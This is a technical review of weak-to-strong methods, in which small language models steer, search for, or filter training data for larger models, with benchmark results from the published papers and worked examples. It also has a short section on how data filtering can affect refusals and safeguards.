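Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same arithmetic, which some of them had introduced in 2021 as DExperts, and tested it on standard benchmarks. They wrote it in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities:

p = softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned)

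Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the large model's logits are (2, 1), which gives the first token a probability of 73%. The tuned small model has logits (0.5, 1.5) and the untuned one has (1.5, 0.5), so tuning lowered the first logit by 1 and raised the second by 1. Adding (−1, 1) to the large model's logits gives (1, 2), which reduces the first token's probability to 27%.

Liu and colleagues steered untuned Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with a tuned and an untuned 7B model. They defined the gap closed as the steered model's improvement over the untuned large model, divided by the improvement from tuning the large model directly. On average across the first five rows below, steering closed 91% of the gap at 13B and 88% at 70B. The percentages for single tasks are calculated from the published scores.

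| Task | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed, 13B | Gap closed, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 95% | 97% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 77% | 53% |
| Toxic output (ToxiGen, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 82% | 65% |
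| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 105% | 121% |
| Python functions (CodexEval) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 71% | 32% |
| Python data science (DS-1000) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 54% | 28% |
| TriviaQA, after tuning on the task | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 84% | 98% |
| GSM, after tuning on the task | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 84% | 76% |

These percentages make proxy-tuning look better than it is because they are measured from the untuned model, which won only 3.7% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm. A developer who has tuned the 7B model already has one that wins 82.5%. Measured from that tuned 7B model, the proxy-tuned 70B model closed 70% of the gap to direct tuning on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM, 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 9% on CodexEval. Its best result was 95% on TriviaQA, where the larger model's knowledge of facts matters most. On DS-1000 it did worse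 than the tuned 7B model alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the results on code are weak because more general pretraining doesn't help once a model has specialized in a domain. Another reason is probably that the directly tuned 70B model learned from a great deal of code during its additional training, and a 7B model's log-ratio can't pass on skills that the 7B model never acquired.

An analysis of individual tokens also suggests that proxy-tuning mainly changes how the large model approaches an answer. On GSM problems, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where tokens set up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where they give the result. On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose the most typically appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

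He, Huang and colleagues (2024) got less favorable results when they re-tested proxy-tuning in *CPT*. They tuned a 7B Llama 2 model on each of six datasets, including trivia and news classification, and used it to steer the 13B model. Proxy-tuning averaged 70.6%, the same as the tuned 7B model alone, while tuning the 13B model directly with adapters reached 76.5%. They then trained the small model with the frozen models' logits added to its own before computing the loss, so that it learned to correct the combined output. This raised the average to 73.0%, but this method requires running the large model throughout training.

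Proxy-tuning also requires all the models to have the same vocabulary, because it adds their scores token by token. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, removed this restriction by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with tuned and untuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2. On the math test GSM8K, the combination scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for the untuned Llama and 51.9% for the tuned OLMo2. On the knowledge test MMLU, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for the untuned Llama and 35.2% for the tuned OLMo2. But on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended instructions, the combination did no better than the tuned OLMo2, with both scoring 33.5%. The comparison doesn't include a directly tuned Llama.

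### Searching for a better continuation

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the large model's probabilities alone and uses the log-ratio to choose among its samples. The search keeps W partial answers. At each step:

1. The large model writes K continuations of each partial answer, each L tokens long.
2. The small pair computes the log-ratio of all W × K extended answers, counting from the start of the answer.
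3. The search keeps the W answers with the highest log-ratios and discards the rest.

It repeats these steps until the answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest log-ratio. If W is 1 and L is unlimited, this is best-of-N sampling, in which the large model writes several full answers and the small pair picks one.

The search can score an unfinished answer by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. This score has some theoretical support. For an optimally tuned model, it tracks how much the expected final reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the untuned model, has changed since the answer began, so a high score should mean that the answer is promising. The search has no explicit penalty for moving away from the large model, but it can only choose text that the large model sampled.

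For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the search kept two partial answers and sampled two 30-token continuations of each, so the model generated about four times as much text as usual. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.4% to 37.9% with a Zephyr pair, and to 39.1% with a Tulu pair. The tuned 7B models in these pairs had win rates of 13.2% and 9.5%, so a small model can evidently help choose among the large model's answers even when its own answers are worse.

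Best-of-four sampling alone reached 36.6% with Zephyr and 36.0% with Tulu. The step-by-step search added another 1.3 points with Zephyr and 3.1 with Tulu, so more than half of the gain with Zephyr came from having several answers to choose from. The gains are modest and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but answers from the search also scored higher than ordinary answers on two separate reward models.

Zhou and colleagues compared the search with direct fine-tuning only on two simpler tasks, writing positive movie reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. A pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered models of up to 8 billion. On summarization, the search nearly matched direct tuning and beat the other steering methods. On reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search where the small and large models shared a vocabulary, after they tuned its strength. They suggest that changing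 single words is enough to make a review positive, while a good summary requires choices about longer stretches of text.

Zhou and colleagues made no such comparison for the 70B model because they couldn't reproduce the training of the Zephyr and Tulu models. The AlpacaEval result therefore shows that a pair of small models can improve a model that developers have already aligned, but not whether further direct training would have improved it more.

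The search permanently discards a partial answer that scores badly at one step. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a tree of partial answers, so its search can return to an earlier branch. It chooses a branch by adding an exploration bonus to the branch's best log-ratio so far. The bonus is larger if the search has rarely visited the branch, if the large model gives the branch a high probability, or if the large model's predictions of what comes next are less certain. The large model extends the chosen branch, the small pair scores the new text, and each parent branch takes the highest score among its children. Finally, the small pair re-ranks the complete answers.

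Ding and colleagues steered eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a 1B Llama pair. The tree search beat Zhou's search on six of the eight, according to both reward models used to score the answers. It lost on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, the two newest instruction-tuned models in the test. The more elaborate search may help less with models that are already well tuned, though two cases are too few to be sure.

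### Letting the small model write the opening

An untuned large model may be able to continue a good answer but fail to start one. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, found that untuned models rarely gave good openings the highest probability, but gave much higher probability to the rest of a good answer once the opening was in place. In their method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, a tuned 3B model called Pilot-3B starts the answer. The large model computes the probability of each drafted token and takes over once the geometric mean over six tokens reaches 0.8. By default, the draft can be up to 512 tokens long.

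This method raised the untuned Llama-3.1-70B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 2.5% to 23.7%, while the Aligner corrector reached 4.7% with the same model. Gemma-2-27B's win rate rose from 3.3% to 23.3%. Scores on mathematics and code stayed level or rose slightly, and each token took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long as in ordinary generation.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the large model. In a sample of 100 answers by Llama-3-70B, the small model had already begun the detailed answer in 57 before the large one took over. A stricter threshold, which makes the small model write more, raised the AlpacaEval score. Song and colleagues also trained Pilot-3B partly on answers from tuned 70B and 27B models, so, as with Aligner, much of what the small model learned about good answers came from larger models.

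The method passed on little of the small model's mathematical ability. Pilot-3B scored 77% on GSM8K, but when it wrote the openings of Gemma-2-2B's answers, the pair scored 39%, compared with 34% for Gemma alone. Song and colleagues observed that the second model takes over early on such problems, so it writes most of the answer.

### Training the large model on the signal

Every method so far needs the small model each time someone asks a question. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the large model to reproduce the log-ratio, after which a developer can discard the small pair. For an answer y with |y| tokens, the loss is

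(1/|y|) × (γ log[π_large(y|x) / π_large,ref(y|x)] − log[π_small,tuned(y|x) / π_small,untuned(y|x)])²

The loss is zero when the large model's log-ratio equals the small model's divided by γ. Setting γ to 1 copies the small model's change, and setting it to 0.1 makes the change ten times as large. This stage needs only one answer per question rather than preference pairs, although Zhu and colleagues used pairs to tune the small model.

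Zhu and colleagues first applied DPO to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which raised its score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 2.4 to 4.0. Training Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the resulting log-ratio raised its score from 39.7 to 49.6, while applying DPO to it directly gave 39.3. Even the signal from a 0.5B model raised the 7B model's score to 45.0. This is the clearest case in this section of a small model's signal beating direct preference training, but Zhu and colleagues don't know why the effect grows in the larger model. Part of the advantage may be that a low γ moves the model further than their DPO settings did.

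The signal was a poor substitute for full post-training. When Zhu and colleagues trained a larger untuned model on the difference between the untuned Qwen2-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version, the larger model's Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. They attribute the small gain to the lack of good supervised fine-tuning. The method also changes all the large model's weights, so it saves preference data but not the memory that direct training requires.

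### What access each method needs

| Method | What it needs from the large model | Same vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning | Scores for the whole vocabulary at every step | Yes, unless converted to bytes |
| Best-of-N sampling | Several complete answers | No |
| Weak-to-strong search | Several continuations of a partial answer | No |
| W2S-AlignTree | Continuations, plus next-token probabilities | No |
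| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Probabilities for a drafted text, and a continuation of it | No |
| Weak-to-strong preference optimization | The weights | Tested only within one model family |

Anyone who can download a model's weights can use all of these methods, but commercial interfaces are more restrictive. The GPT-3.5 Turbo interface that Liu and colleagues used returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens and couldn't continue a partial answer, so they could apply proxy-tuning only to multiple-choice questions, where a single token is enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5% when they steered it with a 7B model trained on articles retrieved for those same questions.

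Zhou and colleagues could run their search on another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, because the search needed only sampled text from it. They used chunks of 100 tokens because the interface had to process the whole text again with each call. With the Zephyr pair, the win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1%, but best-of-four sampling reached 19.6%.

These interfaces date from 2023 and 2024. For a newer commercial model, a developer would need to check how many log-probabilities the interface returns and whether it lets the model continue a partial answer. Best-of-N sampling needs neither feature, so it works with any interface that allows repeated requests.

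## Experiments that filter instruction data with a small model

A filter model only ranks existing answers, so a small model's lack of knowledge might matter less when it filters training data than when it corrects answers.

### Small models that chose data for classifiers

The use of small models to select training data predates chat models. In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) tested it on classifiers, which assign an image or a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Many selection methods first required training a copy of the large model, which cancelled most of the savings in computation. Coleman and colleagues instead trained a much smaller network on the data and used it to choose the examples.

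One of their methods counts forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies an example that it had classified correctly earlier in training. Examples with few such events are easy and probably redundant, so the method keeps the ones with the most.

On CIFAR10, a set of small images in 10 categories, the small network had an error rate of 7.6% and the large one about 5.1%. Even so, training the large network on only the half of the images that the small one selected did not significantly increase its error. Including the time to train the small network, this was 1.6 times as fast as training the large one on all the images. The two networks' rankings of the images agreed about as well as rankings from two training runs of the same network.

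Filtering worked less well on other datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, using either network to remove much of the data raised the large network's error. For predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the data selected by either the small or the large model was no better than a random selection. Since the large models failed too, the size of the filter wasn't the problem. A small model may closely reproduce a large model's ranking, but that only helps if the ranking is useful.

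### The first filters for instruction data

Early work on chat models used large models to filter instruction data. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions and responses that Stanford researchers had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Many of the responses were wrong or irrelevant. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5.

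A GPT-4 judge rated Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters higher after tuning on these examples than after tuning on all of Alpaca or on 9,000 random examples. Human judges compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. They preferred the model tuned on filtered data on 63 prompts and the model tuned on all the data on 33, and rated the other 64 as ties. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the filtered-data model scored 46.1%, slightly below the full-data model's 47.9%.

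In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the target model instead of an outside model to filter the data. They first tuned Llama-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. They then used it to score every example by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how little the instruction helps the model predict the response. After tuning on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest valid scores, the model beat one tuned on the full set, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses in a human comparison. Tuning on low-scoring examples produced the worst model of all the selections tested.

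Running a 7-billion-parameter model over every example is still slow, especially if the developer then discards 95% of them, so the same group tried a much smaller filter.

### How Superfiltering scores an example

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose data for Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. Llama2-13B has about 105 times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-2 needed no extra training.

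The method starts from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a response y of N tokens to an instruction x,

PPL(y|x) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1}))

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity alone is a poor guide to the value of an example, because a response may be hard to predict simply because it contains rare names or odd formatting. The IFD score corrects for this by dividing by the perplexity of the same response without the instruction:

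IFD(y|x) = PPL(y|x) / PPL(y)

Suppose GPT-2 gives three responses a perplexity of 10 when it reads them without their instructions.

| Instruction | Response | Perplexity with the instruction | IFD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a given sentence into the past tense | The same sentence in the past tense | 6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Write a story about a lighthouse keeper | A story about a lighthouse keeper | 9 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
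| Name the capital of Peru | A recipe for pancakes | 11 | 11/10 = 1.1 |

Superfiltering discards the third example. An instruction should make its response easier to predict, so a score of 1 or more suggests that the instruction and response don't belong together. Of the other two examples, it prefers the story, which scored 0.9. The first instruction contains nearly all the words of its response, and a model that can already make use of this presumably has little to learn from the example. The story's instruction gives the topic but leaves most of the writing to the model. In a real dataset, the method ranks all the examples that score below 1 and keeps the highest 5%, 10% or 15%.

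The 2023 paper defined IFD as a ratio of average losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. The same examples fall below 1 under both definitions, but their order can differ. Losses of 1 with the instruction and 2 without it give the same perplexity ratio (about 0.37) as losses of 4 and 5, but the loss ratios are 0.5 and 0.8. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects examples of code for designing computer chips, still uses the cut-off, discarding everything with a loss ratio of 1 or more.

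A drawback of the rule is that the most desirable examples have scores close to those of the examples it rejects. A score of 0.99 may come from a demanding, open-ended task or from a response that barely addresses its instruction, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

### Whether small and large models rank data alike

Superfiltering depends on GPT-2 ranking examples in roughly the same order as the target model. Li and colleagues checked this on Alpaca, on Alpaca-GPT4, which has responses written by GPT-4, and on WizardLM 70k, which has more complex instructions. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table compares GPT-2's IFD ranking with Llama2-7B's and gives the share of selected examples the two had in common.

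| Dataset | Rank correlation | Overlap, top 5% | Overlap, top 10% | Overlap, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 41% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 24% | 40% | 51% |
| WizardLM 70k | 0.80 | 42% | 54% | 61% |

The correlations are high for models so different in ability. Li and colleagues suggest that small and large models learn from similar text and so approximate the same patterns of language, with the large models capturing more detail. Perplexities differed greatly between models, but the IFD scores fell in a similar range.

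The overlaps are much less impressive. Two random selections of 5% would share about 5% of their examples, so an overlap of 24% to 42% is well above chance. But on Alpaca, where 5% is 2,600 examples, nearly 1,900 of those selected with GPT-2 were not selected with Llama2-7B. A correlation covers the whole dataset, including the many easy examples that would not be selected with either model, while the selection depends only on the top of the ranking. The cut-off probably makes this worse, since an example that scores 0.99 with one model and 1.01 with the other would be among the first selected with one and rejected with the other.

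Higher correlation doesn't guarantee more overlap. On Alpaca-GPT4, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 had a slightly higher correlation with Llama2-7B than the smallest version did (0.82 against 0.79), but its top 5% overlapped less with Llama2-7B's (18% against 24%).

### Results of tuning on the selected data

Li and colleagues tuned each target model on the selected data and compared it with the same model tuned on the full dataset. GPT-4 judged both models' answers to 218 test instructions. The paper's "winning score" is 1 plus the net preference rate, so its score of 1.133 for Llama2-7B on 5% of Alpaca corresponds to a net rate of 13.3%. The table gives net rates in percent.

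| Target model and dataset | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca | 13.3 | 10.1 | 19.3 |
| Llama2-13B, Alpaca | 17.4 | 6.9 | 14.2 |
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama2-13B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

All 12 results favor the filtered data. However, with 218 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so most of the Alpaca-GPT4 results can't individually be distinguished from zero. The 1.4% result is a net gain of three questions. It makes sense that filtering helped more on Alpaca, which has more bad responses to remove.

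Human judges reached similar results for Llama2-7B. On 100 instructions, the model tuned on 5% of Alpaca won 50 comparisons, tied 18 and lost 32 against the model tuned on all of it. With Alpaca-GPT4, the model tuned on 5% won 49, tied 5 and lost 46, which is effectively a draw but still useful because it trained on a twentieth of the data.

Scores on standard benchmarks mostly rose as well. The average over four tests of science, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness increased by 0.4 to 2.8 points. General knowledge was the weak area for the 7B model, as it had been for AlpaGasus, and the 7B model's MMLU score fell in five of six cases.

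A random 5% of the data might also outperform the full dataset, so outperforming it doesn't show that the filter chose well. Li and colleagues tested random selection and several other filters with Llama2-7B on Alpaca. The results are again net preference rates against the model tuned on the full dataset.

| Method of selection | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −6.4 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
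| Diversity of instructions only | −7.3 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Highest perplexity, GPT-2 | −73.9 | −43.1 | −39.0 |
| IFD, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 13.3 | 10.1 | 19.3 |
| IFD, GPT-2-large (774 million) | 16.5 | 4.6 | 19.3 |
| IFD, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 6.4 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| IFD, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 9.6 | 19.7 | 15.6 |
| IFD, Llama2-7B (the target itself) | 30.3 | 33.0 | 29.4 |

The random 5% did only slightly worse than the full dataset, with a winning score of 0.936. So most of Alpaca was unnecessary for this test, and a developer could train on much less data without using a filter. The filter did help, since GPT-2's selection was about 20 points better than the random one at 5%. Later re-tests disagree about whether that advantage holds for newer models. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) found that several difficulty scores often did no better than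 random selection, while *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) still found Superfiltering ahead.

Selecting instruction data by perplexity alone worked very badly, even though small and large models agree on perplexity about as well as they do on IFD. As with the Amazon reviews, agreement between the models didn't help because the score itself was a poor basis for selection.

The target model was a much better filter than any of the small ones. With 5% of the data, its winning score was 1.303, compared with 1.133 for GPT-2. When the two tuned models were compared directly, the one trained on GPT-2's selection lost at all three data sizes, by 7 to 24 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the target model selecting the data that suits it best. They present GPT-2 as the practical choice because it filters about 20 times as fast.

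How much performance is lost by using a small filter may depend on the target model and the test. Both papers report AlpacaEval win rates for models tuned on 5% of Alpaca, and their scores for the full dataset are identical. For Llama2-7B, the win rate was 27.8% with the full data, 33.0% with GPT-2's selection and 36.8% with the model's own selection. For Llama2-13B, the figures were 35.0%, 45.7% and 46.8%. GPT-2's selection achieved 59% of the gain from the model's own selection for the 7B model and 91% for the 13B model. If a wider capability gap made the filter less useful, the 13B figure should have been lower, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

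GPT-2's selection also beat one based on ChatGPT's ratings by 3 to 17 points. ChatGPT rated accuracy, while GPT-2's score reflects how demanding the instruction is. The second criterion may have suited this test better, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-2 is a better judge of answers.

### What different selections may have in common

GPT-2 and Llama2-7B selected mostly different examples from Alpaca, yet training on either selection worked better than training on the full dataset. One explanation is that Alpaca contains many interchangeable examples. If 10,000 examples would have roughly the same effect in training, a filter needs to find some of them, but it doesn't much matter which.

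The selections made with Llama2-7B and GPT-2 are far more alike in their types of task than in their individual examples. Li and colleagues counted the main verb and object of each instruction. "Write story" came first in both selections, with 119 cases for Llama2-7B and 117 for GPT-2, and requests for lists and essays were also common. Requests to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence were at the bottom of both rankings.

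*Data Selection Curriculum for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similar result for translation data. It compared two ways of choosing the best 40% of a set of English-German sentence pairs. The two selections overlapped by 47%, barely more than the 40% expected by chance, yet training on either one gave better results than training on the full set.

If this explanation is right, the rank correlations matter less than the paper suggests. A filter could work without ranking difficulty as the target model does, as long as it tends to select the right kind of task. The results for the small filters are consistent with this. GPT-Neo's rankings of the Alpaca data correlated considerably better with Llama2-7B's than GPT-2's did (0.80 against 0.68), but its selections were hardly better, with an average net rate of 15% compared with 14%.

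A much simpler rule, choosing long responses, might then find the same kind of data, since stories and essays are longer than edited sentences. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) reports that this rule raised win rates more than the other methods tested. The test may also have favored such data, because a model trained on essays will probably give more detail, and the instructions to the GPT-4 and human judges listed "level of detail" among the criteria.

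But Llama2-7B's own selections averaged a net rate of 31%, about twice that of any small filter. Either individual examples matter to some extent, or Llama2-7B was better at finding the right kind. The published comparisons don't separate these possibilities. A random selection with the same mix of tasks and response lengths as GPT-2's would have helped.

Li and colleagues found that data can be selected for both difficulty and variety. They used GPT-2 to select 20% of the data and then a small text-comparison model to pick a varied subset, leaving 2% of the original, or 1,040 examples. Llama2-7B did slightly better when trained on these than on the full data, by 2.8% for Alpaca and 7.8% for Alpaca-GPT4.

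### Choosing data by how slowly a model learns it

Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, defined difficulty by how a model learns an example during tuning. If P_0 is the perplexity of a response before training, P_i its perplexity after i passes over the data, and P_n its perplexity at the end, the learning percentage for pass i is

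LP(i) = (P_{i−1} − P_i) / (P_0 − P_n)

LP(1) is the share of the total drop in perplexity that happens during the first pass. Suppose two responses start at a perplexity of 20 and end at 5. The first falls to 8 after one pass, so its LP(1) is 12/15, or 0.8. The second falls only to 14, so its LP(1) is 6/15, or 0.4. Neural networks tend to learn easy examples first, so the method treats the second response as harder and gives it priority.

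To cover many topics, Mekala and colleagues grouped the examples by similarity (1,000 groups for Alpaca) and took those with the lowest LP(1) from each group. Unlike Superfiltering, the method requires tuning the small model on the whole dataset. A faster version divides the first drop by P_0 instead of the total drop, so it needs only one training pass, and it worked about as well.

In the first experiments, each model, ranging from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, filtered its own training data. The hardest third of the data produced better models than the full dataset, and the easiest third produced worse models than random selection. Larger models needed less data. OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, did better with the hardest 3% of Alpaca than with all of it.

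The next experiments used smaller OPT models as filters for OPT-13B. When tuned on the 10% of Alpaca chosen by a 350-million-parameter model, OPT-13B won more than half of its comparisons with the version tuned on the full dataset. Its average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when OPT-13B chose the data. Filters improved with size up to 2.7 billion parameters, where they did as well as OPT-13B's own selection. In another test, Llama2-13B did 4 points better when tuned on the 10% of Alpaca chosen by Llama2-7B than on its own selection.

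These losses are much smaller than the one Li and colleagues found when GPT-2 filtered data for Llama2-7B, possibly because the filter and target came from the same family. The small models had also trained on the dataset before ranking it, and grouping the data by topic guaranteed some variety even if the ranking was poor. Mekala and colleagues also used a different judge, GPT-3.5, because it was cheaper.

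Agreement between the rankings again rose with the size of the filter. Mekala and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Tau was 0.52 between the 350M and 13B models, meaning that they agreed on about 76% of pairs, and 0.69 on Alpaca for a 6.7B filter. As in Superfiltering, the overlap was lowest for the smallest selections, so Mekala and colleagues recommend a filter of at least 2.7 billion parameters when a developer wants to keep only a small percentage of the data.

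The evidence that a small filter beats random selection is weaker here. Mekala and colleagues compared their method with random selection from the same groups and won 54% to 59% of comparisons, but in those tests each model had chosen its own data. They compared the 350M filter with the full dataset, which random selections nearly matched in the Superfiltering experiments. They also compared it with a version of AlpaGasus, using OPT-6.7B as the target model, and it won 50.25% of comparisons, which is a tie. That is respectable for such a small model against GPT-3.5's ratings, although Mekala and colleagues describe those ratings as measuring difficulty, whereas the original AlpaGasus method rated accuracy.

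They also examined by hand 250 examples from the hardest 1% of Alpaca. Responses in that 1% averaged 547 characters, twice the dataset's average of 270. Six of the 250 examples were faulty (2.4%), while people who had cleaned the whole dataset removed only 0.47% of it. A model is slow to learn nonsense as well as difficult material, so a filter that selects difficult examples will tend to select faulty ones too.

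### Instruction-following without measures of harm

Superfiltering and the learning-percentage experiments measure whether a model follows instructions well, not whether it refuses dangerous requests, avoids deceiving people or behaves safely under pressure. Li and colleagues note that AlpacaEval includes no safety evaluation. Their closest test of honesty is TruthfulQA, on which the filtered models improved in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 3.8 points. But avoiding common falsehoods is only one part of honesty, and the paper gives no TruthfulQA scores for random selections of the same size, so the improvement might come from training on less data.

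Neither score favors harmless answers. A dataset might include a long, fluent explanation of why mixing bleach with ammonia makes a better cleaner. Because the response fits its instruction, its IFD score could easily be 0.9, and Superfiltering would keep it. A correct warning of the same length might get the same score. In principle, ChatGPT's accuracy ratings in AlpaGasus could be different for the two responses.

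Calling these filters alignment methods without qualification is therefore misleading. They make it more efficient to teach a model to follow instructions, which is only one stage of alignment, and a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. The developer would still need safety data or further training, and would need to check that the filter hadn't removed the examples that teach the model to be cautious.

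That check matters because filtering can change a model's behavior without affecting its test scores. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) used different methods to select data while tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the models were equally accurate on tasks but differed sharply in how often they refused requests, how long their answers were and how readily they agreed with users' mistakes. These differences were largest when the selection was small, as it is in Superfiltering. Zeng and colleagues therefore argue that developers should evaluate data selection as part of alignment.

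*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports earlier findings that tuning a safety-trained model on Alpaca or Dolly, the two datasets in Mekala's experiments, can weaken its safeguards, even though neither dataset was made with harmful intent. The filtering experiments couldn't have detected this because they used base Llama 2 and OPT models, which had no such safeguards.

Some newer filters target safety. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it shifts a model's internal activations toward complying with requests, and can identify ordinary-looking examples that damage safeguards. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more generally. It estimates each example's influence on that behavior and removes the most influential ones. Scores from one model were useful for filtering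 another model's data, but the target model's own scores generally worked best, as they did for Superfiltering. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger scoring models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

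## What theory predicts when the capability gap widens

Small models have improved larger ones in many experiments, but few of those experiments varied only the capability gap. Simple arithmetic shows why the gap should matter, at least for questions with right and wrong answers.

### Correcting answers

Suppose an upstream model answers a share p of questions correctly. A corrector fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. Accuracy after correction is

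p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

so the corrector helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than pb. If the upstream model is right half the time, the corrector just has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If the upstream model is right 95% of the time, c has to be more than 19 times b. The last column of the table follows one imaginary corrector, which fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones.

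| Upstream accuracy | c must exceed | Change in accuracy if c = 0.4 and b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | b | +17.5 points |
| 80% | 4b | +4.0 points |
| 90% | 9b | −0.5 points |
| 95% | 19b | −2.8 points |
| 99% | 99b | −4.6 points |

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) studies models that correct their own answers using the same two rates, which it calls confidence level (1 − b) and critique score (c). The arithmetic is the same when a separate model does the correcting.

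The corrector in the table breaks even at an upstream accuracy of c/(b + c), or 89%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to many rounds by treating both rates as constant, in which case accuracy approaches the same 89%. In the example, an upstream model that starts at 50% rises to 68% after one round and 77% after two, while one that starts at 95% falls to 92% and then 91%. The paper describes the limit as an upper bound on performance, but this is true only for a model that starts below it.

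In practice, c will probably fall as the upstream model improves, because c is an average over the questions that model gets wrong. Suppose a weak upstream model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. The corrector fixes 60% of the 30 easier ones and 10% of the 20 harder ones, so c is 0.4. A better upstream model gets only 10 questions wrong, all from the harder group, and c drops to 0.1. If b stays at 0.05, the corrector now lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, not the 0.5 points in the table.

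The effect on b is less clear. A small model may have trouble recognizing that a sophisticated answer is right, which would raise b. But a corrector that copies almost everything can be safe even with a very good upstream model. If c is 0.1 and b is 0.001, the corrector breaks even when the upstream model is 99% accurate. Training a corrector to copy, as Ji and colleagues did in Aligner's warm-up, therefore becomes more important as the gap widens.

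### Discarding answers

A small model that only accepts or rejects answers can't spoil them. If it accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, the accuracy among the answers it keeps is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This is higher than p whenever t is greater than f, because the judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f.

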